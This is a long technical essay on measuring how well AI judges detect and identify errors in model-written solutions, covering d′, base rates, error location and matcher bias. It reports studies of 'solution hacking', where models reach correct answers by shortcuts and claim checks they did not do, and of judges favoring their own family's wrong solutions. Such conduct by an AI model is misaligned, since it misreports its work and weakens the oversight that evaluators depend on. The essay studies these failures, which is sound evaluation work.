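Signal-detection theory tries to distinguish between how readily a judge flags solutions and how well it tells flawed ones from correct ones. It models the judge as giving each solution a single number for the strength of the evidence that something is wrong, and flagging the solution whenever that number passes a threshold. Flawed solutions get higher numbers on average, but the numbers for flawed and correct solutions overlap.

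*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two groups' averages in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

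The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge whose flags are unrelated to errors has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the judge tends to flag solutions, and a positive c means it tends not to.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, z(0.958) is 1.728 and z(0.623) is 0.313, which gives a d′ of about 1.41. For GPT-4o, the values are 0.671 and −0.410, which give a d′ of about 1.08. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore ranks first by d′, although GPT-4o ranks first by balanced accuracy. The rankings differ because balanced accuracy scores each judge at the threshold it actually used, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was very low. Under the signal detection model, if both judges had used a neutral threshold (c = 0), Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have got about 76% of its verdicts right and GPT-4o about 71%.

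That prediction matters only if somebody can move the threshold. Dong and colleagues show that this is possible for open models, on the related problem of deciding whether to act. On one test of when to call an external tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time. Adding a fixed adjustment to gemma-2-9b's internal activations moved its criterion from 0.78 to 0.59 and changed its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. People who use a closed model can't adjust its activations, but they can change the prompt, or ask for a graded score and choose the threshold themselves.

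*SnapJudge* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate the severity of problems in 30 proofs from 0 to 10. Seventeen came from withdrawn submissions to a machine-learning conference, and reviewers had pointed out a flaw in each. Reviewers had described the other 13, the controls, as correct. With a threshold of 5, the judge flags 12 of the flawed proofs and 2 of the controls. The median control scored 4, so a threshold one point lower would flag about half of them. The *area under the ROC curve* doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed proof gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, which here is 0.81. The ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

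### What d′ takes for granted

How firm is the reversal between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o? If all the verdicts are independent, the difference of 0.33 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.23, so chance could easily account for it. The difference in c is 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.12. The two judges certainly differed in how readily they flagged, and GPQA Diamond Plus is too small to settle which was more skilled. (o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o in d′ is more than three standard errors.)

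The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for flawed and correct solutions. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a similar assumption on three small models answering trivia questions, using the probability that a model gave its own answer as the evidence. The spreads were unequal in all 42 conditions. They are probably unequal for worked solutions too, since some errors are blatant and others barely visible. This makes little difference to the ranking here, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would lose its lead over GPT-4o only if the evidence were about one and a half times as spread out for correct solutions as for flawed ones.

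If a strong judge catches all 95 flawed solutions in Modified TheoremQA, z(1) is infinite and so is d′. Cacioli applies the usual correction, adding half a catch to the count and one solution to the total before dividing. The catch rate becomes 95.5 ÷ 96, and z is about 2.56. For judges that catch all or nearly all the flawed solutions, d′ therefore depends partly on the correction and the number of solutions.

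A criterion also does not carry over from one benchmark to another. Dong and colleagues warn that an estimate of c from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. If a test builder replaced half of the seeded errors in GPQA Diamond Plus with subtler ones, the catch rate would fall and c would rise, as though the judge had become more reluctant to flag errors, even with its threshold unchanged.

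### When few solutions are flawed

Half of the solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus are flawed. Suppose instead that o3-mini reviews 1,000 solutions of which 50, or 5%, are flawed, and that it flags flawed and correct solutions at the same rates as it does on the benchmark. It would catch about 48 of the 50 flawed solutions but also flag about 423 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one in ten of its roughly 471 flags would be right.

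The odds that a flagged solution is flawed equal the odds before judging multiplied by the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 2.15 for o3-mini and 2.20 for GPT-4o, so their flags are right about equally often at any given base rate, although GPT-4o misses six times as many errors. At a base rate of 5%, a judge needs a ratio of 19 for half of its flags to be right. A judge with a catch rate of 95.8% would therefore need a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

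The judge's passes are more useful than its flags here. Of the 529 solutions that o3-mini passes, about 2 are flawed, so a pass reduces the chance of an error from 5% to 0.4%. An expert who read only the flagged solutions would do a little under half the reviewing and see nearly all the errors. An author who received the same flags without an expert to sort them would spend most of the time defending correct work.

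Lu and colleagues measure this benefit directly with *verifier gain*. When a model keeps writing solutions until the judge accepts one, verifier gain is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all its solutions that are correct. With o3-mini's rates, the gain is 43 percentage points if half of the solutions are flawed, since 93% of those it accepts are correct. If 5% are flawed, the gain can't exceed 5 points however good the judge is. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of solver and judge, and the predicted gain matched the actual gain better when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had three.

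These calculations assume that the catch rate stays the same as the solvers change, which is doubtful. Lu and colleagues found that judges with better problem-solving scores were more likely to accept a wrong solution if they or another model in the same family had written it. A solver that makes fewer mistakes may also make subtler ones.

People also use judges to compare models, and then the total number of flags matters more than the individual flags. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show that the difference between two models in the share of solutions flagged equals the true difference in the share of flawed solutions multiplied by *Youden's J*, which is the judge's catch rate minus its false-alarm rate. J is 0.51 for o3-mini, so a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to about 5. It is 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.34 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Balanced accuracy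 is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is why Collot and colleagues recommend it for choosing a judge.

In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and judge B catches 47, but B raises fewer false alarms. B has the higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45), while A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting judges by balanced accuracy identified the one that best ranked the models 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' rates at random from the full range between 0 and 1, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about real judges. The argument from J does not depend on the simulation.

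GPT-4o would have been better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet for ranking models by how often they err. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been the better of the two at screening solutions for an expert who needs to catch every error, and o3-mini would have been better still.

### Intervals, repeated runs and prompts

Recchia and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.752 to 0.846 around the best F1 on GPQA Diamond Plus. The interval for Modified TheoremQA, which has half as many pairs, is 0.819 to 0.925. Each F1 is the highest of several judges' scores, so it tends to slightly overstate that judge's performance.

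The usual formulas for such intervals assume independent verdicts, but here the solutions come in pairs that share a question. A judge that can answer a question correctly will probably get both verdicts right, while one that struggles with the topic may flag both solutions and get only one verdict right. Recchia and colleagues allow for this with a *cluster bootstrap*. For GPQA Diamond Plus, they draw 191 questions at random from the original 191, with replacement, so some questions appear several times and others not at all. They keep both verdicts for each question drawn and compute F1 for the new sample. They do this 1,000 times and base the interval on how much the scores vary.

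Ignoring the pairing can make an interval too narrow or too wide. The interval is too narrow if the judge tends to get both verdicts on a question right or both wrong, because 382 verdicts then contain less information about its accuracy than 382 independent ones would. It is too wide if the judge tends to flag both solutions or pass both, because its mistakes on one kind of solution then offset its successes on the other, and balanced accuracy varies less than the standard formula predicts.

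Repeated attempts at the same question cause a similar problem. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports an audit of 105 GPQA solutions that cover only 47 distinct problems. If a judge gave the same verdict on every solution to a problem, those 105 verdicts would provide no more information than 47 independent ones. Comparisons between two judges are also affected, and the safest method is to resample the questions and compute both judges' scores on each new sample, because a hard set of questions lowers both.

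Models can also give different verdicts on the same solution, since they usually generate text partly at random. Recchia and colleagues ran each evaluation once. A single run gives a fair estimate of the average, but it cannot show how often the verdict on a particular solution would change, which matters to the person who wrote the solution.

Running the judge several times and rejecting a solution if any run flags it should catch more flawed solutions but also raise more false alarms. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tried this on 94 mathematical proofs with a model they had trained to check proofs. Accepting a proof only if it passed all eight runs raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 77% to 85%, and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted only from 81% to 79%. If the runs had been independent, only 19% of the valid proofs would have passed all eight.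 The runs' verdicts were clearly correlated, which limited the false alarms but also let 15% of the invalid proofs pass every run.

The wording of the prompt is harder to account for, because an interval does not include its effect. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in wording could affect their results. They asked the judge to identify any errors as well as give a verdict, which might well encourage it to flag errors. The prompt in *SnapJudge* instead states that every published proof has problems, so the judge has to decide how serious they are.

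Dong and colleagues tested one effect of wording by reversing their questions so that "no" rather than "yes" meant the model should act. For 4 of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "no". A judge might similarly prefer the word "flawed" or "correct", and evaluators would have to ask the question both ways to detect this.

The scores a judge is allowed to give also matter. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a rule that required three passing verdicts gave a different result from human graders on 121 of 1,000 proofs. It passed 45 that the graders had failed. The graders had given 32 of those 45 a score of 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to either pass a proof they judged mostly correct or give it almost no credit.

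A change of procedure can reduce both missed flaws and false alarms, which improves the judge's skill rather than just shifting its threshold. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares prompting GPT-5.4 directly with using a system that checks a proof step by step. With the direct prompt, the model missed flaws and raised pedantic objections, and its results varied slightly between runs. The step-by-step system caught all 10 flawed proofs, passed 8 of the 11 valid ones, and gave the same verdicts every time. In one of its false alarms, it objected to a division by entries that the stated condition allowed to be zero. Specialists assume that such entries are positive, but the proof didn't say so. These rates are very uncertain because they come from only 21 proofs.

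### Judges from 2026

Newer models have superseded every judge tested in *FindTheFlaws*. The best evidence on these newer models comes from similar datasets, mostly of mathematical proofs, so the scores below are not direct updates of the paper's 2025 scores.

On 200 university-level proofs in *FaithSieve*, GPT-5.4 caught 66 of the 70 flawed proofs and flagged 22 of the 130 correct ones. Its catch rate of 94% is about the same as o3-mini's on GPQA Diamond Plus, but its false-alarm rate is 17%, compared with o3-mini's 44.5%. On 350 olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 caught 96% of the flawed proofs and flagged 22% of the correct ones. If 5% of proofs were flawed, almost a quarter of its flags would be right at the university-level rates. The *FaithSieve* system, which adds evidence from formal mathematics, caught 64 of the 70 flawed university proofs and lowered the false-alarm rate to 7%. About two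 in five of its flags would be right if 5% of proofs were flawed.

Kong and colleagues got worse results with harder material. They collected 888 proofs that models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems, and kept those on which another model's repeated verdicts tended to disagree. Experts then labeled each proof valid or invalid, without counting small, fixable errors against it.

| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
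|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 1.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 6.0% | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 1.49 | 1.05 |

The rates are averages over four runs, and d′ and c are calculated from them. GPT-5.5 caught almost twice as many invalid proofs as Claude Opus 4.8, but their d′ values are nearly equal. On these figures, the judges differ mainly in their threshold for calling a proof invalid. This conclusion is fragile because Claude Opus 4.8's threshold was so high. If the evidence were just 10% more spread out for invalid proofs than for valid ones, GPT-5.5 would be better at telling them apart. Graded scores from both judges would help to show whether it is.

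The number of false alarms GPT-5.5 raises also depends on how strict a judge should be. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of its 95 rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A journal referee might agree with GPT-5.5 on a few of them.

The tendency to flag solutions as flawed doesn't seem to be consistent across a company's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged most of the correct solutions it read, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged hardly any. Claude Sonnet 4, released between those two, recognized only 27 of 103 correct proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 91. The tests differ too much to compare the versions fairly, but a user could not have predicted one result from another.

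Results also depend on the task. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed its work. GPT-6 Astra ranked first of 19 models. All 19 were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. Their programs accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones.

The audit in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* is closer to the original trials because it uses GPQA questions. GPT-5.6 and a Claude Opus model both reviewed 57 solutions that an earlier checking procedure had approved. The final answer matched the answer key in 49 of them, but GPT-5.6 accepted only 39 solutions and the Claude model 36. GPT-5.6 therefore rejected at least 10 solutions with matching answers, and the Claude model at least 13. These rejections may be false alarms, or the solutions may have reached the right answer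 by bad reasoning, but we can't tell which without expert labels for the reasoning.

GPQA Diamond Plus avoids this ambiguity by using only flawed solutions with a wrong final answer, so its catch rates don't measure how well judges detect errors that leave the answer correct. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), three judges reviewed 720 mathematics solutions before and after a change to one intermediate number. The change contradicted the surrounding steps but left the final answer correct. The judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. For this kind of error, the catch rate was no higher than the false-alarm rate, and d′ was about zero. When the final answer was wrong instead, two of the judges' acceptance rates fell by 47 to 98 percentage points.

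## Naming the actual error

A judge can reject a flawed solution for a false reason. The flawed solution to the electron question, for example, adds amplitudes in step 4 where it should add probabilities, and concludes that the second device always finds "up". Suppose a judge replies, "Flawed. Step 1 should use cos²θ, which gives 1/4, not 3/4." The verdict is right, so the judge gets full credit for detection. But cos²θ is the rule for polarized light, and step 1 was correct. An author who followed this advice would swap 1/4 and 3/4 throughout the solution, add them in step 4, get 1 again and still choose option D. The judge would also reject the correct solution, which starts with the same step.

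Detection scores include an unknown number of verdicts in which the judge flagged a flawed solution for the wrong reason. On GPQA Diamond Plus, o3-mini flagged 44.5% of the correct solutions. If it raised mistaken objections just as often to the 191 flawed solutions, those objections alone would have led it to flag about 85 of them. Identification scores exclude such verdicts because the judge must also give the right reason.

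### Location, description and kind

A judge can identify the step where an error occurs, describe the error, or classify it by type. These need separate scores because a judge can get one right and another wrong.

An error's location is the easiest part to mark. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level. The judge returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct, and a program checks the number against the experts' label. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions whose first error the judge locates and the share of correct solutions it passes. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 out of 100, and GPT-4o averaged 61.9.

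Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because the status of later steps is debatable. If a solution finds x = 2 when x should be 3, the next steps may follow valid algebra and still produce wrong numbers. Benchmarks differ in how they treat later steps. The prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, counts any step based on an earlier error as incorrect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about sound recordings, also counts such steps as incorrect, but counts a later step as correct if it abandons or corrects the error.

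A step number also depends on how someone divided the solution into steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some models wrote many short fragments and others wrote long paragraphs, so they had another model redivide the solutions more evenly. A judge that picks the right long paragraph has narrowed the error down less than one that picks the right line. A judge's score also depends on how many guesses it gets. *FLAWS* (2025), which tests judges on 713 errors inserted into research papers, lets a judge name several candidate passages. GPT-5, the best of five models, identified 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten passages.

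A description contains more information than a step number, but someone has to decide whether it matches the expert's.

The kind of error is the hardest of the three to score reliably. Adding amplitudes in the electron solution could reasonably be labelled a conceptual error, a misapplied formula or an unwarranted assumption. *ProJudge* (2025) labels the error type of each wrong step across several subjects, and some of its solutions contain as many as eight wrong steps of four types. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators for error types in a pilot study, but dropped the question because 74.5% of the answers fell into two categories. Zheng and colleagues left out error types because they considered the categories unworkable.

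*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) has the judge fill in separate fields for location, type and evidence. For a local error, the judge must quote the exact words it objects to. If the solution answers a different question from the one asked, the judge can write "whole solution" instead. If the judge reports a missing justification, it must name what remains unproved, and "not shown" isn't enough. These requirements make it harder to pass off a vague objection as identifying the error, and they let a scorer see which part of an objection is wrong.

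### Which solutions to count

An identification score also depends on its denominator. Suppose one judge flags 20 of 100 flawed solutions and names the error in all 20, while another flags 90 and names the error in 45. The first judge identifies 100% of the errors in the solutions it flags, but only 20% of all the errors. The second scores 50% and 45%. The two scores are related by:

identification among all flawed solutions = catch rate × identification among flagged flawed solutions

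Someone who relies on the judge to find errors needs to know the share of all flawed solutions in which it names the actual error. An author who has just received a criticism cares more about whether the criticism is right. The share among flawed solutions that the judge flagged comes closer to measuring that, but it leaves out false alarms on correct solutions.

Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions that three models had written for physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They inserted no errors themselves and found a false step in 107 of the solutions. Eight judges then reviewed the solutions without seeing the correct answers. On average, they missed 38% of the flawed solutions, flagged a step before the first error in 15% and one after it in 21%, and located the first error in 26%. When they flagged a flawed solution, they therefore identified the first error about 42% of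 the time.

### The matcher and its results

For GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA, Recchia and colleagues score a judge by the share of all flawed solutions for which the matcher classifies the judge's and the expert's descriptions as referring to the same first error. Flawed solutions that the judge misses therefore lower its score.

In the preprint, Recchia and colleagues report that GPT-4o identified the error in 41.0% of the flawed solutions in GPQA Diamond Plus, o3-mini in 61.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 65.4%. In the conference version, o3 has the best score, 69.1% (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 75.8%). On Modified TheoremQA, the best score is 87.4%.

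Recchia and colleagues take GPT-4o's low score as a sign that noticing an error and explaining it are distinct abilities. Dividing by the catch rates makes the contrast with o3-mini smaller. GPT-4o named the error in about 55% of the flawed solutions it flagged, and o3-mini in about 65%. If GPT-4o had caught as many flawed solutions as o3-mini and still named 55% of their errors, it would have scored about 52%. Roughly half of the 21-point gap between the two models therefore comes from solutions that GPT-4o passed as correct. (Perhaps somewhat less than half, because the errors it missed were probably harder to explain as well.)

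The share of flags that give the right reason is even lower. o3-mini named the seeded error in 118 solutions but raised about 268 flags, including those on correct solutions, so 44% of its flags identified the error. If 5% of solutions contained an error and o3-mini's flagging and naming rates stayed the same, about one flag in fifteen would identify the error.

Recchia and colleagues say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the matching, but the identifier they print, claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The identifier is probably more reliable, because software uses it to select the model. Both models also served as judges, so either way the matcher marked some of its own descriptions. If the matcher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that model's seven-solution lead over o3-mini in the preprint depends partly on its own marking. A mild preference for its own way of explaining things could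 account for that lead.

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the matcher may systematically favor certain descriptions or styles of explanation. It might favor a verbose judge by giving credit whenever the right error appears somewhere in a long list of objections, and it might deny a terse judge credit for an accurate remark such as "step 4 treats the paths as coherent" when the annotation has a full sentence on the same error.

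### What the 78.5% figure compares

In the conference paper, Recchia and colleagues compare their best score on GPQA Diamond Plus with 78.5%, which their chart labels an expert baseline. No human expert took the test. The figure is how often o3 agreed with the annotations when given both labeled versions of a solution. The labels showed which version was wrong, and o3 could compare the two to find where they diverged. A human expert reviewing one unlabeled solution would have neither advantage. In the text, they call the figure a baseline "analog" and state that they have no human baselines for these two datasets.

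Since o3 also has the best score as a judge, the comparison shows how much the extra information helped one model. It identified the error in 132 of the 191 flawed solutions without help and in 150 when it saw both versions. Recchia and colleagues conclude that models miss some errors that they can find when given correct information, which seems fair. On Modified TheoremQA, the best judge and the comparison figure differ by only 3 solutions out of 95.

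Even with both versions available, o3 disagreed with the annotation on 41 solutions, which limits what the scores can measure. A judge that scored 80% might already be as accurate as the annotations and the matcher can show. But 78.5% isn't a strict ceiling, because another judge could agree with the annotator where o3 did not. The preprint reports a similar figure, 73.8%, but attributes it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the text and to o3-mini in a caption.

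Results from the other datasets give little idea of how human experts would do on GPQA Diamond Plus. In the medical dataset, a single clinician identified the annotated error in 34.4% of the flawed solutions, compared with 80.4% for the best model. On arguments about surgery, a majority vote of three clinicians scored 84.6%, slightly above the best model's 81.9%. The tasks and the number of experts behind each baseline both differ, and the single clinician may have been a weak comparison.

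### Right conclusions from faulty reasoning

Errors are hardest to identify when the conclusion is right, because nothing about the result suggests that anything went wrong. GPQA Diamond Plus leaves out these cases, which are common elsewhere, especially on hard problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those in their hardest set, which includes olympiad problems. The solutions were written by models from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages are out of date.

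Recchia and colleagues built one test entirely from such cases. Their Python650 dataset contains programming problems, proposed programs, and model-written arguments about whether each program works. In the subset called Alt Meta Python650, every argument has the right verdict on the program but does not identify the program's actual flaw. For example, the model might write that a program fails because it sorts a list in the wrong order, when it fails only on an empty list. Rejecting the electron solution over step 1 is the same kind of mistake. The judge has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

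The best model named the actual error in 40.1% of the 294 arguments, up from 23.6% in the preprint. Human experts managed 26.4%. The paper prints an interval of 74.1% to 86.7% under the model's score, which must be a misprint, since it doesn't contain 40.1% and matches the interval for the medical dataset. A simple calculation gives about 35% to 46%. On the broader Meta Python650 set, which includes arguments with wrong verdicts, the best model scored 76.8% and experts 59.6%. Recchia and colleagues reviewed the failures on the harder subset and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments that reached the right verdict.

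The 26.4% measures how often an expert's explanation matched the reference explanation. When an argument has several faults, two competent programmers may name different ones, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that experts failed to understand three-quarters of the arguments. Likewise, the model's higher score means that it agreed with the reference more often, but it may or may not have understood the code better.

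Yeadon and colleagues looked more closely at how these errors affected the solutions. Of the 154 physics solutions with correct final answers, 24 contained a false step, and the judges flagged about half of those on average. In eight of the 24, the error was in a line of reasoning that the solution later repaired or abandoned. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had slips in the numbers or algebra that did not affect the answer. Only two had no valid argument for their conclusion. One of these correctly answered "down" to a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency, but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency actually goes down because the mute adds mass.

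A judge that passes a solution with a repaired slip may be making a sensible decision, yet it gets the same score as one that accepts the violin argument. The study includes only two cases of the more serious kind, too few to measure how well judges recognize them.

### Shortcuts without a false step

Some faulty solutions have no first error to locate. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's solution to a problem that required identifying a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% thallium and stopped. Every statement was true, but the model never checked thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so it had shown only that its guess was possible.

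Ren and colleagues call it *solution hacking* when a solution reaches the correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning the question was meant to test. Whether a technique counts as a shortcut depends on how the solution uses it. For example, trying candidates is legitimate if the solution first narrows the possibilities and then rules out the other candidates, but not if it stops at the first one that fits.

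PhD-level experts labeled 300 solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, olympiads and similar sources, about 100 each in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One expert read each solution without knowing the verdict of an earlier model *auditor*, and later reviewed the label. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions. The researchers had deliberately included many solutions that the auditor had flagged, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how common shortcuts are.

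A panel of three models, voting by majority, agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions. It missed 40 of 103 confirmed shortcuts and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 legitimate solutions. The panel found 76% of the shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where a judge often has to work out the competing compounds itself. The single auditor had a related weakness. It tended to check whether a solution looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the solver had done the work. In one case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The auditor accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867.

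Asking a judge to look for wrong steps works poorly here. Ren and colleagues tried a step checker modeled on *ProcessBench* on 226 solutions with correct answers. It flagged 85% of the shortcut solutions, but also 53% of the legitimate ones because of local slips. If a judge flags a shortcut solution because of an arithmetic slip, it has not identified the actual error.

The auditor model and the experts agreed only weakly on the type of shortcut. Ren and colleagues used categories such as guessing the answer, guessing a formula and searching numerically, plus "other". The auditor and the expert chose the same category for 32 (47.8%) of the 67 solutions that both had flagged. Chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, given how often each used the categories. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.213. The auditor put 45 of the 67 solutions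 in "other", while the experts put 27 there. The auditor matched the expert on 12 of the 40 solutions that experts had put in a specific category. No two experts labeled the same solution, so we can't tell how much they would disagree among themselves.

Ren and colleagues then had the panel review 3,528 solutions by eleven models. Among solutions with correct answers, the panel classed 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's as shortcuts. Ren and colleagues describe such figures as lower bounds, because the panel misses shortcuts at a higher rate than it wrongly flags legitimate solutions. But if both error rates were the same as on the expert-labeled set, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever they made up less than about 30% of the solutions. Its false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary solutions, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems. Even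 so, the GPT-4.1 figure is safer to treat as a lower bound than the Gemini figure.

Whether a shortcut counts as an error depends on the study's rules. The thallium solution might have no error under the rules of Yeadon and colleagues, who don't treat a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is incomplete. Ren and colleagues, however, would reject the solution. A judge could therefore do well in one study and badly in the other without being inconsistent, even though both use questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

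### When experts name different errors

Even with a shared definition, experts often disagree about where an error begins. In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They were within one step of each other 64% of the time. They disagreed most often about exploratory reasoning, meaning an approach that is tried and then dropped. The researchers eventually decided to count a false claim made during such an attempt as an error, but not the unsuccessful attempt itself.

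This lowers the scores of good judges as well as bad ones. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, a separate review by two models and the final label all marked the same step, the judges' average rose from 26% to 38%. Those errors may also have been easier to find, so unreliable labels may not explain the whole increase. Even on these solutions, the judges failed to locate the error most of the time.

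One remedy is to use more annotators. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level mathematical training, and brought in up to two more if needed to get three who agreed. They discarded solutions that never reached three matching judgments. Together with a few other exclusions, this removed about 30% of the solutions. The first three experts had all agreed on only 48% of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set. The procedure produces more reliable labels, but it probably removes many of the hardest cases, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. *ProJudge* uses a less laborious method, in which annotators relabel a random subset to measure agreement and discuss difficult cases at regular meetings.

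Another remedy is to accept an answer within one step of the label. This raised the average location score in the study by Yeadon and colleagues from 26% to 37%, but it also made lucky guesses more likely. A judge that flagged the same solutions and picked steps at random would have gone from about 8% to about 21%. To correct for this, they calculate:

skill = (observed score − chance score) ÷ (1 − chance score)

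The result is 0.199 for the exact step and 0.201 with the tolerance, so the judges were not narrowly missing the right step. A fairer tolerance would accept only the steps that the annotators consider defensible as the first error. In the electron solution, an editor's ambiguous remark in step 2 might make both steps 2 and 4 acceptable, but not step 3.

The matcher needs checking too. Experts could review a random sample of its decisions for each judge, without knowing which judge wrote the description. If the matcher has the same error rates for every judge, it shrinks the differences between their scores but keeps their order. For example, a matcher that accepts 95% of accurate descriptions and 10% of inaccurate ones would turn true scores of 40% and 70% into 44% and 69.5%. Researchers can correct the scores once they know those two rates. If the error rates differ between judges, a single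 correction won't work, and the ranking may be wrong.

*AudioProcessBench* uses two models from different families to annotate solutions, and the kind of human review depends on whether they agree. The same approach would suit matchers. Experts would mainly read the descriptions on which two matchers disagree, plus a smaller sample of the rest in case both make the same mistake. Recchia and colleagues have published their full evaluation output, so other researchers could check the existing matches this way without rerunning the judges.

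## Checking a solution versus solving the question

A judge can also reach the right verdict without following the solution's reasoning. In the electron example, the correct choice is A and the flawed solution ends in D. A judge that can answer the question correctly on its own can reject that solution from its last line alone.

This is the main objection to treating scores on GPQA Diamond Plus as a measure of error detection. It runs as follows:

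1. Every flawed solution in the dataset argues for a wrong choice, and every correct solution argues for the right one.
2. The judge can see which choice a solution argues for.
3. A strong judge usually knows the right choice, either because it can solve the question or because it saw the published answer during training.
4. A judge that knows the right choice can give the right verdict by comparing it with the solution's choice.
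5. A high detection score is therefore no proof that the judge can find errors in reasoning.

The first two premises are true by design. Whether the third is true depends on the judge, since GPT-6 Astra answers about 96% of the original Diamond questions correctly and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o answered about half. It is unclear how much of the 96% comes from memorization, because GPQA's questions, answers and explanations have been public since 2023.

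The fourth premise describes what a judge could do, and real judges may do something else. But it leads to a prediction. Suppose a judge ignores the steps, picks its own choice and rejects every solution that ends in a different one. If it answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong choices, then:

- False-alarm rate = 1 − a
- Catch rate = 1 − (1 − a) ÷ 3
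- Balanced accuracy = (1 + 2a) ÷ 3

With GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, such a judge would catch 99% of the flawed solutions and flag 4% of the correct ones. With 50%, it would catch 83% and flag 50%. GPT-4o actually caught 75% and flagged 34%, so it passed more solutions of both kinds than the prediction allows. It apparently accepted some solutions whose answers it would not have reached itself, which means that the text of the solution influenced it. (The comparison is rough, because the versions of GPT-4o may differ and some answer choices changed.)

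It is harder to score well on identification this way, because comparing answer letters cannot reveal that step 4 adds amplitudes. A judge with its own complete solution can still look for the point where the two solutions diverge, and o3 did better at naming errors when Recchia and colleagues gave it both versions.

### Is solving a fair way to check?

A defender of the benchmark could reply that solving the question is a good way to check a solution. A physicist marking the electron problem would probably work out 5/8 first and then look for where the student went wrong. Solving the question first also makes a reader less likely to be persuaded by a false argument. Someone who only needs to know whether the answer is right has no reason to care how the judge reached its verdict.

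This reply is sound for questions that the judge can solve. On other questions, a judge that trusts its own answer will reject correct solutions. It also gains nothing when a problem is much easier to check than to solve. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of factorization, where finding a number's prime factors is hard but multiplying proposed factors is trivial.

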